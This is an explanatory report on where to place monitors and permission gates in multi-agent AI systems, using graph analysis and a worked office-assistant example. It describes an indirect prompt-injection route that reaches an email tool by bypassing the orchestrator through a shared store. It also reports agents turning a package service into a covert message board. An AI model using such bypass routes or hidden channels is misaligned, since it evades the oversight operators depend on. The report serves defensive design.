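# Where to Place Monitors and Permission Checks in AI Agent Systems

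## What is a chokepoint in an AI agent system, and what does a check placed there do?

A chokepoint in an AI agent system is a component, or a small set of components, that every route from given points of entry to given points of effect must cross. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model reads its context, calls a tool such as a web search or a code interpreter, reads the result, and repeats until the task ends. Companies now join several agents into one system, where a sentence from a web page can pass through four or five components before it has any effect on the outside world. The operator will want to inspect some of what passes through and block some of it. Each check takes time and money and is another piece of software that can fail, so it makes sense to look for chokepoints, where a few checks can cover many routes.

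### The parts of an agent system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one commercial design. A lead agent takes the user's question, saves a plan to memory and creates subagents, which search the web in parallel and return what they find. A separate agent then adds the citations. The lead agent is an orchestrator, an agent that hands tasks to other agents and collects their results.

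Agents can also pass information to one another through a shared store, such as a database, file system or document that several of them read and write. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) covers both this arrangement and the use of an orchestrator. When one subagent needs another's finding, the orchestrator has to relay it, and details are often lost in summaries after several such handoffs. A shared store avoids this relay, but it also removes an intermediary where messages could be inspected.

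Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a component act on an outside service. The credentials each component holds determine which services it can reach directly. If a coding agent holds the password to the email service, it can send mail directly, even if the architecture diagram shows no such route.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The application that contains the agent, called the host, runs one or more clients, which connect to servers that offer tools and data. In the Model Context Protocol's draft architecture, each client talks to exactly one server, so an agent with six servers has six separate channels that meet only in the host. The protocol has also been stateless since its July 2026 version, meaning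 that every request is self-contained (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026). A check between client and server therefore has to keep its own record if its result depends on what happened earlier.

The draft specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP, 2025) requires hosts to obtain a user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but it acknowledges that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles. It asks implementers to build the consent flows and access controls. A team that adopts MCP therefore gets a common format for tool calls but still has to build the check on them.

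### An example system, drawn as a graph

A component graph shows each component as a node, with an arrow from A to B if A can pass data or a command to B. A source is a component where untrusted or sensitive information enters the system. A sink is a component, such as an email service or a payment interface, where an action takes effect outside the system.

The small office assistant below has eight components and twelve arrows.

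| Node | Component | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|
| W | Web input (the source) | R |
| R | Research agent | O, D |
| O | Orchestrator | R, C, K, T |
| C | Coding agent | O, T |
| K | Calendar agent | O |
| D | Shared store | C |
| T | Tool proxy | E |
| E | Email service (the sink) | none |

The tool proxy T is a tool gateway, which is software between agents and their tools that tool calls are supposed to pass through. The system follows a hybrid design that Anthropic describes as common, in which an orchestrator manages the overall workflow and agents use a shared store for the part of the work that needs close collaboration. Here, R and C collaborate through the shared store D.

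Arrows show the direction in which data moves, so when the coding agent reads the store, the arrow runs from D to C, even though C makes the request. A missing arrow means that data can't move directly between those components in the real system. The only arrow into E comes from T, which means no other component holds a working credential for the email service. If somebody pastes that credential into the coding agent's configuration, the drawing is wrong because it lacks an arrow from C to E.

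The example also leaves out some data flows. A real web request sends some data out in the address it asks for, and a real tool proxy sends results back to the agents. Without arrows for these flows, the example has one way in and one way out, so a reader can check the arithmetic by hand.

### Monitors and gates

A monitor records an action or raises an alert while the action goes ahead. A gate is a check that an action or message must pass before it proceeds, and it can refuse the action or hold it until someone reviews it. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, builds this distinction into AgenticRV, a software layer that attaches checks to agent frameworks. AgenticRV lets an operation continue when it reports an observation event, but for a decision event it holds the operation until the checks return a result. An MCP request that the software reports before it is sent is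 still only an observation unless someone has configured the software to hold it.

Anthropic monitors the agents in its research product by tracing their decision patterns and the structure of their interactions, without looking at the contents of individual conversations. This tracing let engineers work out why agents were failing at searches that looked easy. The monitor is useful for diagnosing such failures, but it would not stop an agent from sending a bad email.

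*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses the term "compromise recording" for recording a breach instead of preventing it. It gives the example of an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can take the papers but the owner will find the damage. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that computer systems rarely relied on this approach, because a break-in usually leaves no physical damage and a clever attacker can undo the logical damage, including the stored record of tampering. An agent with write access to its own log is in much the same position as that attacker. Recording also helps most when knowing about the loss is useful afterwards. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, a commander who learns that a tactical plan has leaked can draw up a different one. Recording is less useful when an agent emails the wrong customer, since the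 company can only apologise once it finds out.

### Most of the traffic, or all of it

Suppose that 95 of every 100 messages in a hypothetical system pass through the orchestrator. A monitor there that samples one message in ten adds little overhead and gives a fair picture of ordinary work, including which tools the agents call, how often they call them, and where tasks stall. The five messages that take other routes hardly matter for that purpose. But a gate at the orchestrator would leave those five unchecked, and an attacker who can influence the route needs only one of them. A route from source to sink that does not cross the gate is called a bypass. A system has complete mediation when every route to the protected action crosses the gate.

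People often call a component a chokepoint when most traffic crosses it. That loose usage is fine for sampling, but a guarantee requires that no path bypass the component, and traffic counts are unlikely to reveal one that does. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that errors which open an unwanted access path go unnoticed in normal use, because normal use doesn't usually include attempts to exercise such paths. If an operator sees every message cross the orchestrator for a month, a path around it may still exist that no ordinary task used.

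### The reference monitor

The classic account of a gate without bypasses comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of the references the program's user may make. A reference monitor can refuse a reference, so this report calls it a gate despite its name. The list is easiest to picture as a matrix, with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, credits the underlying ideas to Lampson and to Graham and Denning, among others.

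Anderson attached three requirements to the mechanism:

- The system must invoke it always, on every reference.
- It must be tamper-proof, because a mechanism that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise they have no basis for certifying that it works in every case.

The checks must always run, and Anderson argued that any program that has to run with them suspended counts as part of the security apparatus, so it must also be tamper-proof and small. If a gate in an agent system inspects the sub-agents' tool calls but lets the orchestrator's own calls through, the orchestrator becomes part of the gate. But the orchestrator is a language model that reads text from the web, so it is far from tamper-proof, and it is too large to test exhaustively. A gate that relies on a second language model's verdict is also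 too large to test exhaustively, though it may still catch a good deal.

Anderson used GCOS III, the operating system of the HIS 635 computer, as a bad example. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But the program had to call the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran in a state where the hardware suspended the memory check. If the supervisor itself counts as the checking mechanism, that mechanism contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

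Under complete mediation, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles, a system should check every access to every object for authority. They wrote that the check has to cover start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They also advised designers to distrust any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. An agent framework that stores "the user approved email" for the rest of a session is such a scheme.

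It is hard to identify the source of an agent's request. When the coding agent asks the tool proxy to send an email, the request may stem from the user's task or from a note in the shared store that originally came from a web page. Security researchers call a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of a less privileged caller a confused deputy, and Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, treats every agent that acts for a chain of delegators as a potential one. Tallam also extends complete mediation from every access to every step of the agent's loop, because permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send an outside email, but doing both in one session is a leak, and a check that judges each request alone will allow it. The paper names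 seven points where a policy engine can intervene, from forming a plan to writing the audit record. Tallam has measured the core of that engine but has not yet evaluated the full system on a live agent benchmark, so the argument for seven points rests on reasoning about the design.

Ferrando turns the old requirement into a short proof. Let *u* be the sequence of effects that the system has completed, *x* the effect now waiting, and *L* the set of safe sequences. *L* contains the empty sequence, and every opening stretch of a safe sequence is itself safe. Four conditions have to hold:

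1. Every effect passes through an installed gate.
2. Checks and effects happen one at a time, so that the gate judges *x* against the real *u*.
3. A mandatory gate rejects every *x* that would take the sequence *ux* outside *L*.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the gate itself, actually stops the effect.

The system starts with the empty sequence, which is safe. A rejected *x* leaves *u* unchanged, and a released *x* yields a sequence in *L*, so by induction the system never leaves *L*. Nearly all the engineering work is in making the conditions true. A tool call that a programmer forgot to wrap breaks condition 1. If the rule allows one outside email per task and the gate checks two at the same moment, both pass because neither has been sent yet, and both go out.

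### Two routes and one gate

Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction for any agent that reads it to email a false invoice to a customer. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack in which hostile text reaches an agent through its own tools.

On the four-arrow route W-R-O-T-E, the research agent fetches the page and includes the line in its report to the orchestrator. The orchestrator wrongly treats the line as part of the task and calls the email tool. The tool proxy forwards the call to the email service, which sends the invoice.

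The route W-R-D-C-T-E has five steps. The research agent fetches the same page and saves its notes in the shared store. Later, perhaps after several days, the coding agent reads those notes while working on something else, follows the hidden line and calls the email tool through the proxy. The hostile text never passes through the orchestrator, though the orchestrator may well have started the coding agent on its job. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in their principle of least common mechanism that every mechanism users share is a potential path for information between them. A person who approves tool calls may also miss the connection. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes approval screens that show each agent's tools separately, so that no single view contains the whole chain. Nguyen and colleagues drew up the threats with a generative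 model and had an expert review them, so this is more a plausible failure than a documented one.

If the office can have only one gate, a gate at the orchestrator would miss the route through the store, even though seven of the twelve arrows touch the orchestrator, more than touch any other node. The orchestrator would probably also score well on betweenness, which measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. An orchestrator can also receive very little of what its sub-agents read. In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a sub-agent reads a customer's full order history and the main agent receives a summary of 50 to 100 tokens, or a few dozen words.

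Both routes pass through the research agent and the tool proxy. A gate at the research agent would have the full text of the page, but it would have to judge that text before anyone had proposed an action. A gate at the tool proxy would have a specific email and recipient, but it might have no record of what prompted the email. Ferrando proves that if two histories give a check identical information but require different decisions, the check cannot get both right. It can refuse both, but it would then block some legitimate email.

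A gate that covers the two routes traced by hand may not cover the others that the twelve arrows allow from W to E. The general problem is to find a cut, a set of nodes or arrows whose removal leaves no route from the sources to the sinks. The calculation is only as reliable as the list of arrows it uses.

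## How do you find every route that information and actions can take?

The office assistant example supplied its twelve arrows, but in a real system somebody has to find them, and they come from several places. Source code declares some of the links, account settings and firewall rules create others, and some exist only because two agents have access to the same folder. A team can work through these places in order and add arrows as it goes.

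### Building the graph step by step

1. List the components and, next to each, the credentials it holds. The office assistant has eight components, and only the tool proxy holds the email password. If several agents run under one account, each of them can do everything that account can do.
2. Add the links that the code declares, which means who hands work to whom and who may call which tool. The orchestrator exchanges messages in both directions with the research, coding and calendar agents, which makes six arrows. The orchestrator and the coding agent may both call the tool proxy, so the count rises to eight.
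3. Add everything that one component can write and another can read, such as files, memory, package repositories and message queues. The research agent writes to the shared store and the coding agent reads from it, which brings the count to ten.
4. Add network reach, meaning the outside addresses each component can connect to. The research agent can fetch web pages and the tool proxy can connect to the email service. That completes the twelve.
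5. Run the system on real tasks, collect the traces and compare them with the drawing. A link that appears in the traces but not in the drawing means that somebody missed it earlier or has changed the system since.

If the team skips the third step, the drawing lacks the two store arrows and shows only two routes from the web to the email service, W-R-O-T-E and W-R-O-C-T-E. Both pass through the orchestrator, so it looks like a perfect place for a gate. The store arrows add two more routes, W-R-D-C-O-T-E and W-R-D-C-T-E, and the second, traced earlier, bypasses the orchestrator. These four are the only routes that don't pass through any component twice.

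It isn't always obvious what counts as a write, but *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) offers a usable rule. It calls for a check on any operation of an always-on personal assistant whose effect leaves the agent's process, outlasts the session, or changes something that another user or program will later read. By that rule, the drawing needs nodes for scheduled jobs, start-up files and the reusable instructions that some agents write for themselves, as well as databases.

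### What a scan of the source code recovers

Software can do much of the second step and some of the third. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads Python programs written with any of five agent frameworks and builds a graph of their agents, prompts, tools, memory and approval rules. Its example program has a research agent that can search the web, a second agent that can send email once someone approves, and a session object that holds their shared memory. The framework lets the research agent hand its task to the email agent because of one argument in the research agent's definition, even though neither agent's functions call the other's. To find such links, the tool uses a list of 143 framework constructs and the arrows each one implies. When one agent writes to a memory object and another reads it, the tool draws a path from the writer through the object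 to the reader.

Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow and two older tools on 60 projects. AgentFlow found a median of 17 nodes and 28 edges per project. One older tool found a median of 4 nodes and no edges, and the other found 2.5 nodes and 2 edges. Neither found any data-flow links. A team that maps its system with a tool like the older two gets a list of parts with hardly any routes between them.

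AgentFlow draws every dependency that the program permits, since nobody can predict from the code which tool a model will choose. This produces false alarms. The researchers checked 100 reports that text from a prompt could reach a sensitive tool, and judged 73 to be real risks. In 25 of the other 27, the path existed but ended somewhere fairly harmless, such as a read-only database query. Missed risks matter more to anyone who wants to find every route. The researchers found nine among 100 agents that had privileged tools and no reports against them, mostly where programmers had written their own wrappers or attached tools while the program was running.

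*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) applied a different scanner to 67 agent repositories and found 23,866 sensitive operations, such as running a command or writing a file. The scanner traced an input back from 41% of them and found a possible guard near 13%. The other 59% may still receive untrusted input, because the scanner follows values only through nearby code, and its method for JavaScript and TypeScript is weaker than its method for Python. Operations without a nearby guard may also be guarded elsewhere, for example in a cloud account's settings. The scanner doesn't infer which identity the program will run under, what that identity may do, or what the system will authorise at run time. Source code that shows an agent calling the email tool therefore doesn't reveal whether the agent's account could reach the email service without it.

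### A package service that became a message board

At OpenAI in 2026, the real links between agents differed greatly from the declared ones. The company was training and evaluating agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and meant to keep most of the agents apart. But many sandboxes could reach one internal service that supplied software packages, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the agents used this service as a message board. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, investigated independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents involved between 7 and 13 July at about 1,200.

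A diagram of the declared message links would show no connection between any two of those agents, but adding shared services would connect them all, because any agent could pick up what another left on the package service. That connection exists whatever the service is meant for, and clearing its contents doesn't remove it. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, which wiped the messages, but the agents had a new message board within days. An internal team had seen some of this activity in late May, but OpenAI says its significance was not apparent to the people who led the July response.

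### Designed, observed and possible routes

In *SentinelAgent*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) use two graphs of the same system. The static graph comes from the system's architecture and shows every interaction the design allows, while the dynamic graph is built from traces of actual runs. They also note that real systems often fail to enforce who may use which tool. When that happens, components can do more than the design allows, so a third graph is needed to show the routes their actual permissions make possible.

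The office assistant's designed graph has the twelve arrows. Suppose a month of traces shows all of them except the arrow from the coding agent to the tool proxy, because the coding agent sent no email that month. Suppose also that all four agents run under one service account, which can read and write the shared store and call the tool proxy. This shared access adds six store arrows and two tool arrows to the designed graph.

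| Graph | Drawn from | Arrows | Routes from W to E | Routes that avoid the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | Code and configuration | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Observed | One month of traces | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Possible | Permissions held | 20 | 17 | 3 |

The observed graph is the dangerous one to rely on for a gate, because its one missing arrow makes the orchestrator look like a complete chokepoint. More logging won't fix this, because a log can't contain a route that no task has used yet. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough et al., 2026) measured something close to this in experiments where one agent's bad output spread through a system. Of the 76 harmful actions that could still have been prevented when the alarm went off, only 1 had already been issued, and the other 75 were going to come from work that had not run yet.

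The possible graph, by contrast, includes too many routes. It has 17, and no one intends to use most of them, such as the research agent passing a note to the calendar agent through the store. All 17 pass through the tool proxy, but if the shared account had one more permission, to read the file where the proxy keeps its email password, every agent would have a direct route to the email service. An agent with a command line, an account with broad permissions and open network access can reach almost anything, and a graph that connects nearly everything gives little help in deciding where to place a gate.

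The solution is to change the permissions and redraw the graph. If the research agent gets only write access to the store, the coding agent gets read access, and the proxy refuses calls from anyone but the orchestrator and the coding agent, the possible graph shrinks back to the twelve designed arrows. A team that wants a guarantee has to use the possible graph, since an attacker has no reason to keep to the design. The observed graph is enough for a monitor that only samples ordinary work.

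Zhan and colleagues combine the observed and possible graphs to contain a fault that has already spread. When an alarm goes off, their system starts with the tasks now running and adds one hop to the next events that each task's permissions allow. The combined graph grows with the amount of work in progress, not with the length of the log. One hop is too short for a permanent gate, because an attacker who has weeks can take several.

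### Routes across time

A note that one agent stores and another reads a week later is a route between them, even if the two agents never run at the same time. He et al. point out that in systems with a shared record, such as Microsoft's Magentic-One, a misleading entry may cause no visible trouble in the round when an agent writes it. The harm can appear several rounds later, when another agent acts on the entry. An investigator who looks only at the later run will see that the agent followed its notes, but not how the misleading entry got there.

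Information can also change form along the way. Maloyan and Namiot trace one case through the source code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs continuously. An email arrives with a tip about a daily health check and a web address. The assistant saves a summary to memory. Days later the owner asks for "that daily health-check", and the assistant creates a scheduled job that contacts the address, which belongs to the attacker. The route runs from the email through memory and the assistant to the scheduler, and by the time the job runs no agent needs to be involved. The trace shows that this route exists in the code, but Maloyan and Namiot leave measuring how often such attacks succeed to a later study.

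Order matters too. A store can only pass on what somebody has already put there, so a route through it counts only if the read follows the write. Zhan and colleagues build this into their provenance graph, a record made during the run of which later step read which output. Write *t*<sub>taint</sub>(*u*) for the time at which step *u* became contaminated, and *t*<sub>use</sub>(*u*→*v*) for the time at which step *v* used its output. Contamination passes from *u* to *v* only if

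*t*<sub>taint</sub>(*u*) ≤ *t*<sub>use</sub>(*u*→*v*).

Suppose the coding agent reads the shared store at 9:00, the research agent saves notes from a hostile page there at 10:00, and the coding agent sends an email at 11:00. The page can't have caused the email by the route W-R-D-C-T-E, even though every arrow of that route appears in the log, because the coding agent's only read came before the notes were saved. If the coding agent had read the store again at 10:30, the page could have caused the email.

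This rule helps an investigator narrow down what happened. A map for placing gates should still include the arrow from the store to the coding agent, because the agent may read the store again tomorrow. The rule also needs reliable timestamps. Zhan and colleagues assume that clocks on different machines differ by a bounded amount, while Ferrando's AgenticRV orders events by when they arrive at one central point and does not model how to reconstruct their order across machines. If two clocks can differ by a minute, a write and a read recorded thirty seconds apart should count as a possible route.

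Even a log with perfect timestamps can't show whether a model used what it read. Zhan and colleagues assume that a task used everything delivered to it unless the task declares otherwise. They also add an arrow between successive turns that share a conversation memory. In their smart-home test, an assistant read a device schedule with one corrupted entry, and every later turn of that assistant counted as contaminated, though some may have had nothing to do with the schedule. This assumption makes the tracking less precise, but the alternative is to trust the model's own account of what influenced it.

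### What the instruments record

Most tracing tools follow calls from one service to another. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard, records each operation as a span with a start time, an end time, a parent and some tags. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) argues that this approach works poorly for agents. An out-of-date memory record at step 3 can cause a failure at step 18, but the spans don't record how up to date a memory was or what information the model used in its reasoning. A trace of the office assistant might show that the coding agent read the store, but not which earlier page the text came from. A team can partly fix this by recording an identifier, writer and time for every stored item, and by logging the identifier at each read.

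Traces from inside the agent framework also miss what scripts do. When an agent runs a script, the framework records one tool call, but the script's actions happen in a separate process. Monitoring at the level of the operating system captures the script's file and network activity but not its purpose. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) links that activity to the agent's exchanges with its model. It runs small programs inside the Linux kernel to capture the exchanges after decryption and record the processes, files and connections that follow. It then matches the two records using three signals: which process started which, whether an action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model reply, and whether a file name or address in the reply appears in the action.

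On three programming tasks, each run three times, AgentSight slowed the work by 2.9% on average. With six coding agents on one project, it showed that some were delaying each other by locking the same files. Nobody had declared those files as a link between agents, so the fifth step should find arrows like this. But the evidence is a few case studies, which don't measure how many links the tool misses. A half-second window also can't connect an email to a note from last week. Making that connection still requires a record of the store's reads and writes.

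### Which arrows a check can hold

For each arrow, the team also needs to know whether its software can hold what passes along that arrow (a decision event) or only report it (an observation event). Ferrando lists what AgenticRV can do with LangGraph (a framework that lays out an agent's work as a graph of steps), MCP, and A2A (a protocol for messages between agents).

| Software | Can hold for a decision | Can only report |
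|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Start of a run, explicit state updates, guarded tool calls | Individual steps, the branch chosen, model calls, reads of state |
| MCP | Tool calls, resource reads and session start, if wrapped | Results, errors, cancellations |
| A2A | Outgoing messages and task requests, if wrapped | Status updates, replies, failures |

A LangGraph trace can therefore show that work moved from the research step to the coding step, but AgenticRV can't refuse that move by itself. It has to wait for something it can hold, such as the coding agent's next guarded tool call. Calls that bypass the wrapper produce neither kind of event, and AgenticRV can't see what happens inside another company's agent even when it receives that agent's status messages. It helps to mark every arrow on the map as "can hold", "can only report" or "no events", because a gate can go only on a "can hold"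 arrow, even if another place on the graph looks more natural.

Arrows that can only report still matter, because they may carry facts that a gate elsewhere needs. In one of Ferrando's tests, an agent could send a report about an incident only if someone had approved it for that incident. The approval happened in LangGraph and the report went out through MCP. With events from both, the checks stopped all six bad reports and released both good ones. When Ferrando removed the LangGraph events from the approval check, it also blocked the two good reports, because it had no evidence of approval. When he restored those events but erased the label saying which incident each belonged to, the check released one bad report because it accepted another incident's approval. The test was constructed and had only eight requests, but the errors follow directly from the missing information.

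### Comparing the graphs, and keeping them current

The comparison in the fifth step has to continue after launch, because people add tools and change permissions. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* advises teams to use their traces to map who communicates with whom, and to raise an alert when the map departs from the documented trust boundaries. It also recommends statistical baselines, such as the usual number of messages between each pair of agents. The documented design is the safer standard for finding undeclared routes. If two agents were already exchanging notes through a forgotten folder when the team collected its baseline, the baseline will count that traffic as normal.

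The right response to a mismatch depends on which graphs differ. If a route appears in the traces but not in the design, the team should investigate it, then either add it to the drawing or close it. If the permissions allow a route that the design doesn't need, it is best to revoke the permission. The hardest case to act on is a designed route that never appears in the traces, like the coding agent's access to email in the quiet month. That route stays open until someone revokes the access, so it should stay in the drawing until then, even if it seems unused.

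## Does the most central component make the best gate?

The most central component is not always the best place for a gate, though a team with a finished map will probably look there first. Network researchers have several measures of centrality, and betweenness, which is based on shortest paths, seems the most suitable for choosing where to put a gate. In the office assistant, the orchestrator has by far the highest betweenness, but hostile text can get around a gate there. Every outgoing email must pass through the tool proxy, which ranks third.

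### Betweenness in the office assistant

Linton Freeman, a sociologist, gave betweenness its first formal definition in 1977. For two nodes *s* and *t*, write σ<sub>*st*</sub> for the number of shortest paths from *s* to *t*, and σ<sub>*st*</sub>(*v*) for the number of those that pass through *v*. The betweenness of *v* is

*C*<sub>B</sub>(*v*) = Σ<sub>*s*≠*v*≠*t*</sub> σ<sub>*st*</sub>(*v*) / σ<sub>*st*</sub>

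where the sum covers every pair in which *v* is neither the start nor the end. If all the shortest paths for a pair go through *v*, the pair adds one point to its score. If half of them do, it adds half a point.

The office assistant has 56 ordered pairs of components, and 38 of them have a path from the first component to the second. The web input W has two shortest paths to the coding agent C, W-R-O-C and W-R-D-C, so O and D get half a point each and R gets a full point. The only shortest path from W to the email service E is W-R-O-T-E, so R, O and T get one point each. Adding up the points from all 38 pairs, without scaling for the size of the graph, gives the totals below.

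| Component | Betweenness | Routes from W to E that cross it |
|---|---|---|
| O, orchestrator | 17 | 3 of 4 |
| R, research agent | 9 | 4 of 4 |
| T, tool proxy | 6 | 4 of 4 |
| C, coding agent | 5 | 3 of 4 |
| D, shared store | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| K, calendar agent | 0 | 0 of 4 |

Only one route, W-R-D-C-T-E, avoids O, and it runs through the shared store. The coding agent lies on as many routes as the orchestrator, but its score is less than a third of the orchestrator's.

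The tool proxy's score of 6 is low, but it is the highest the proxy can get in this drawing. It leads only to E, so it can get at most one point for each of the six other components that might send something there. A gate that guards one sink tends to sit near the edge of the graph, where betweenness is usually low.

### Most pairs have nothing to do with the gate

The gate has to stop text that enters at W from causing an email at E. That pair is one of 38 and contributes one of the orchestrator's 17 points. Nine of the other points come from pairs that start or end at the calendar agent, which isn't on any route from W to E. If the office added a travel agent that, like the calendar agent, exchanged messages only with the orchestrator, the orchestrator's score would rise from 17 to 28 and the tool proxy's from 6 to 7. The four routes from W to E would stay the same, so the orchestrator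 would be no better as a gate.

The score is the right measure for monitoring messages sent at random. Fink and Spoerhase's *Maximum Betweenness Centrality* describes it as the probability that a monitor at a given node sees a message sent between two randomly chosen nodes along a randomly chosen shortest path. The paper also counts messages that the node itself sends or receives. On that basis, if the random pair is one of the office assistant's 38 connected pairs, a monitor at O has a 28 in 38 chance (74%) of seeing the message, and a monitor at T has a 13 in 38 chance (34%). The orchestrator is clearly the better place to watch ordinary traffic of that kind. The paper suggests detecting malicious data packets as one application, but that only works if the attacker chooses the start, end and path as randomly as everyone else does.

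The same difficulty affects other measures of importance. *Objective Transfer in Single-Node Network Criticality* (Uğurlu, 2026) examines how well the most critical node for one purpose serves another. It compares three measures of the damage from removing a node: how many pairs lose contact, how small the largest remaining piece is, and how many pieces remain. The best node for separating pairs always achieves at least 2 − √2, or about 59%, of the best possible reduction in the largest piece. But there is no such minimum when the number of pieces matters. For example, if a centre is joined to two hubs, each with ten leaves, removing the centre shrinks the largest piece the most, to 11 nodes, but leaves only two pieces. Removing a hub leaves 11 pieces. None of these measures shows whether a particular source can still reach a particular sink, so even the 59% minimum doesn't apply to gates.

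### A high share of the paths still leaves a way round

Restricting the centrality score to paths between W and E does not solve the problem. There is only one shortest path between them, so R, O and T each score 1, the highest possible value, which would make the orchestrator a perfect gate. But the score leaves out the route through the store, because that route takes five steps and the shortest takes four. The office assistant does not favour the shorter route, since the coding agent reads the store whenever its task calls for it.

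Some versions of betweenness also count longer routes. If all four routes counted equally, the orchestrator would score 3/4. This score is more informative, and it is high enough for a monitor that samples ordinary work, but a gate must be on every route the system allows, which requires a share of exactly 1.

### Why the best pair may leave out the best single node

Betweenness also scores nodes one at a time, and two nodes with high scores may cover mostly the same paths. If the office uses two monitors, choosing by score places them at O and R, which together cover 32 of the 38 pairs, counting as Fink and Spoerhase do. O and the shared store D cover 34, although D's score is only 1. Most of what passes through the research agent also passes through the orchestrator, whereas the store carries traffic that bypasses the orchestrator.

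Group betweenness deals with this overlap by scoring a whole set of nodes *S* at once:

GBC(*S*) = Σ<sub>*s*≠*t*</sub> σ<sub>*st*</sub>(*S*) / σ<sub>*st*</sub>

Here σ<sub>*st*</sub>(*S*) is the number of shortest paths from *s* to *t* that contain at least one node of *S*, so a path that passes through two monitors counts only once. Finding the best set of a given size is NP-hard, so no known method is both exact and fast on every large graph.

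Dolev and colleagues instead use a greedy method, which starts from the monitors already in place and repeatedly adds the node that covers the most additional traffic. *Incremental deployment of network monitors based on Group Betweenness Centrality* (2009) gives a guarantee that *k* monitors added this way cover at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the most additional traffic that any *k* could cover. Each step shrinks the gap between the greedy selection's coverage and that of the best *k* monitors by at least 1/*k*, because at least one of the best *k* would close that much of the gap and the greedy choice adds at least as much traffic. After *k* steps, at most (1 − 1/*k*)<sup>*k*</sup> of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/e.

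Fink and Spoerhase built graphs on which the greedy method does hardly better than 63%, so that is the best guarantee anyone can prove for it. They also considered monitors with different costs. Picking the most additional coverage per unit of cost then guarantees only about 39%. The guarantee returns to 63% if the search also tries every starting set of up to three nodes within the budget, but this takes much longer.

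In the office assistant, the greedy method picks O first. C and D tie for second, and either brings the coverage to 34 of 38 pairs, the most that any two monitors can achieve. If C is chosen, R comes third and the coverage reaches 37 pairs, still with no monitor at the tool proxy. O and C together block all four routes from W to E, as do O and D, but the method doesn't select monitors for blocking routes. T alone would block all four, but if only one gate were allowed, the method would choose O.

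Many agent systems are small enough that the team doesn't need an approximation. The median project that AgentFlow mapped had 17 nodes, and a laptop can score all 680 possible sets of three. The 63% guarantee is more useful for a company-wide network with thousands of nodes. Even there, it applies only to coverage, and a set of gates that covers 63% of the traffic still leaves many paths that bypass it.

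Choosing monitors one at a time can also produce a worse set than choosing them together. Uğurlu gives the example of a path of five nodes, where the objective is pairwise connectivity. The goal is to remove nodes so that as many pairs as possible are disconnected, counting every pair that includes a removed node. The path has ten pairs. Removing the middle node disconnects eight of them, more than any other single node. Removing the second and fourth nodes disconnects all ten, but removing the middle node and any other disconnects only nine, so the best pair doesn't include the best single node. Group betweenness gives the same figures on this path because only one route connects each pair of nodes.

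Uğurlu found that, across all connected graphs with four to seven nodes, keeping the best single node and adding the best partner for it reduces the damage by at most a quarter compared with the best pair. That loss may be acceptable for a monitor, but a team that installs one monitor this year and expects to add another next year should work out the best pair now or be prepared to move the first one.

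### What centrality is good for

Betweenness is quick to calculate and needs only the drawing, so it is a sensible first screen for deciding which components to examine more closely. The standard algorithm scores every node in time proportional to the number of nodes multiplied by the number of links.

The package service that OpenAI's agents turned into a message board shows how such a screen could help. Suppose a graph had included that service, with arrows to and from each of about 1,200 otherwise isolated agents. The service would have been the only connection for about 1.4 million ordered pairs of agents, and every agent would have scored zero. Such a high score for a component that was only supposed to deliver software is a good reason to investigate it, but someone has to add those arrows to the graph before the score can be calculated.

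A high score can also point to a component that may become overloaded, or whose failure would delay much of the system. Designers can use the score to help decide how often to sample a component. *MASTER* (2025), a framework for testing the security of multi-agent systems, ranks agents by their roles and their positions in the network, and its defence monitors the more important agents more often.

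Some experiments do find that well-connected agents have unusual influence. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) used the naming game, in which agents try to agree on a name for something through repeated exchanges with their neighbours. The most efficient way to control the outcome was to put agents that never change their answer in the best-connected positions. This attack doesn't tamper with any agent or hide instructions in messages, so a filter for malicious text would not detect it. A monitor at the hubs has a better chance of detecting that the same answer keeps coming from the same place. But the number of neighbours matters a great deal in this game because the attacker has to persuade a population. An attacker who wants one false invoice sent needs to persuade only one agent with access to email.

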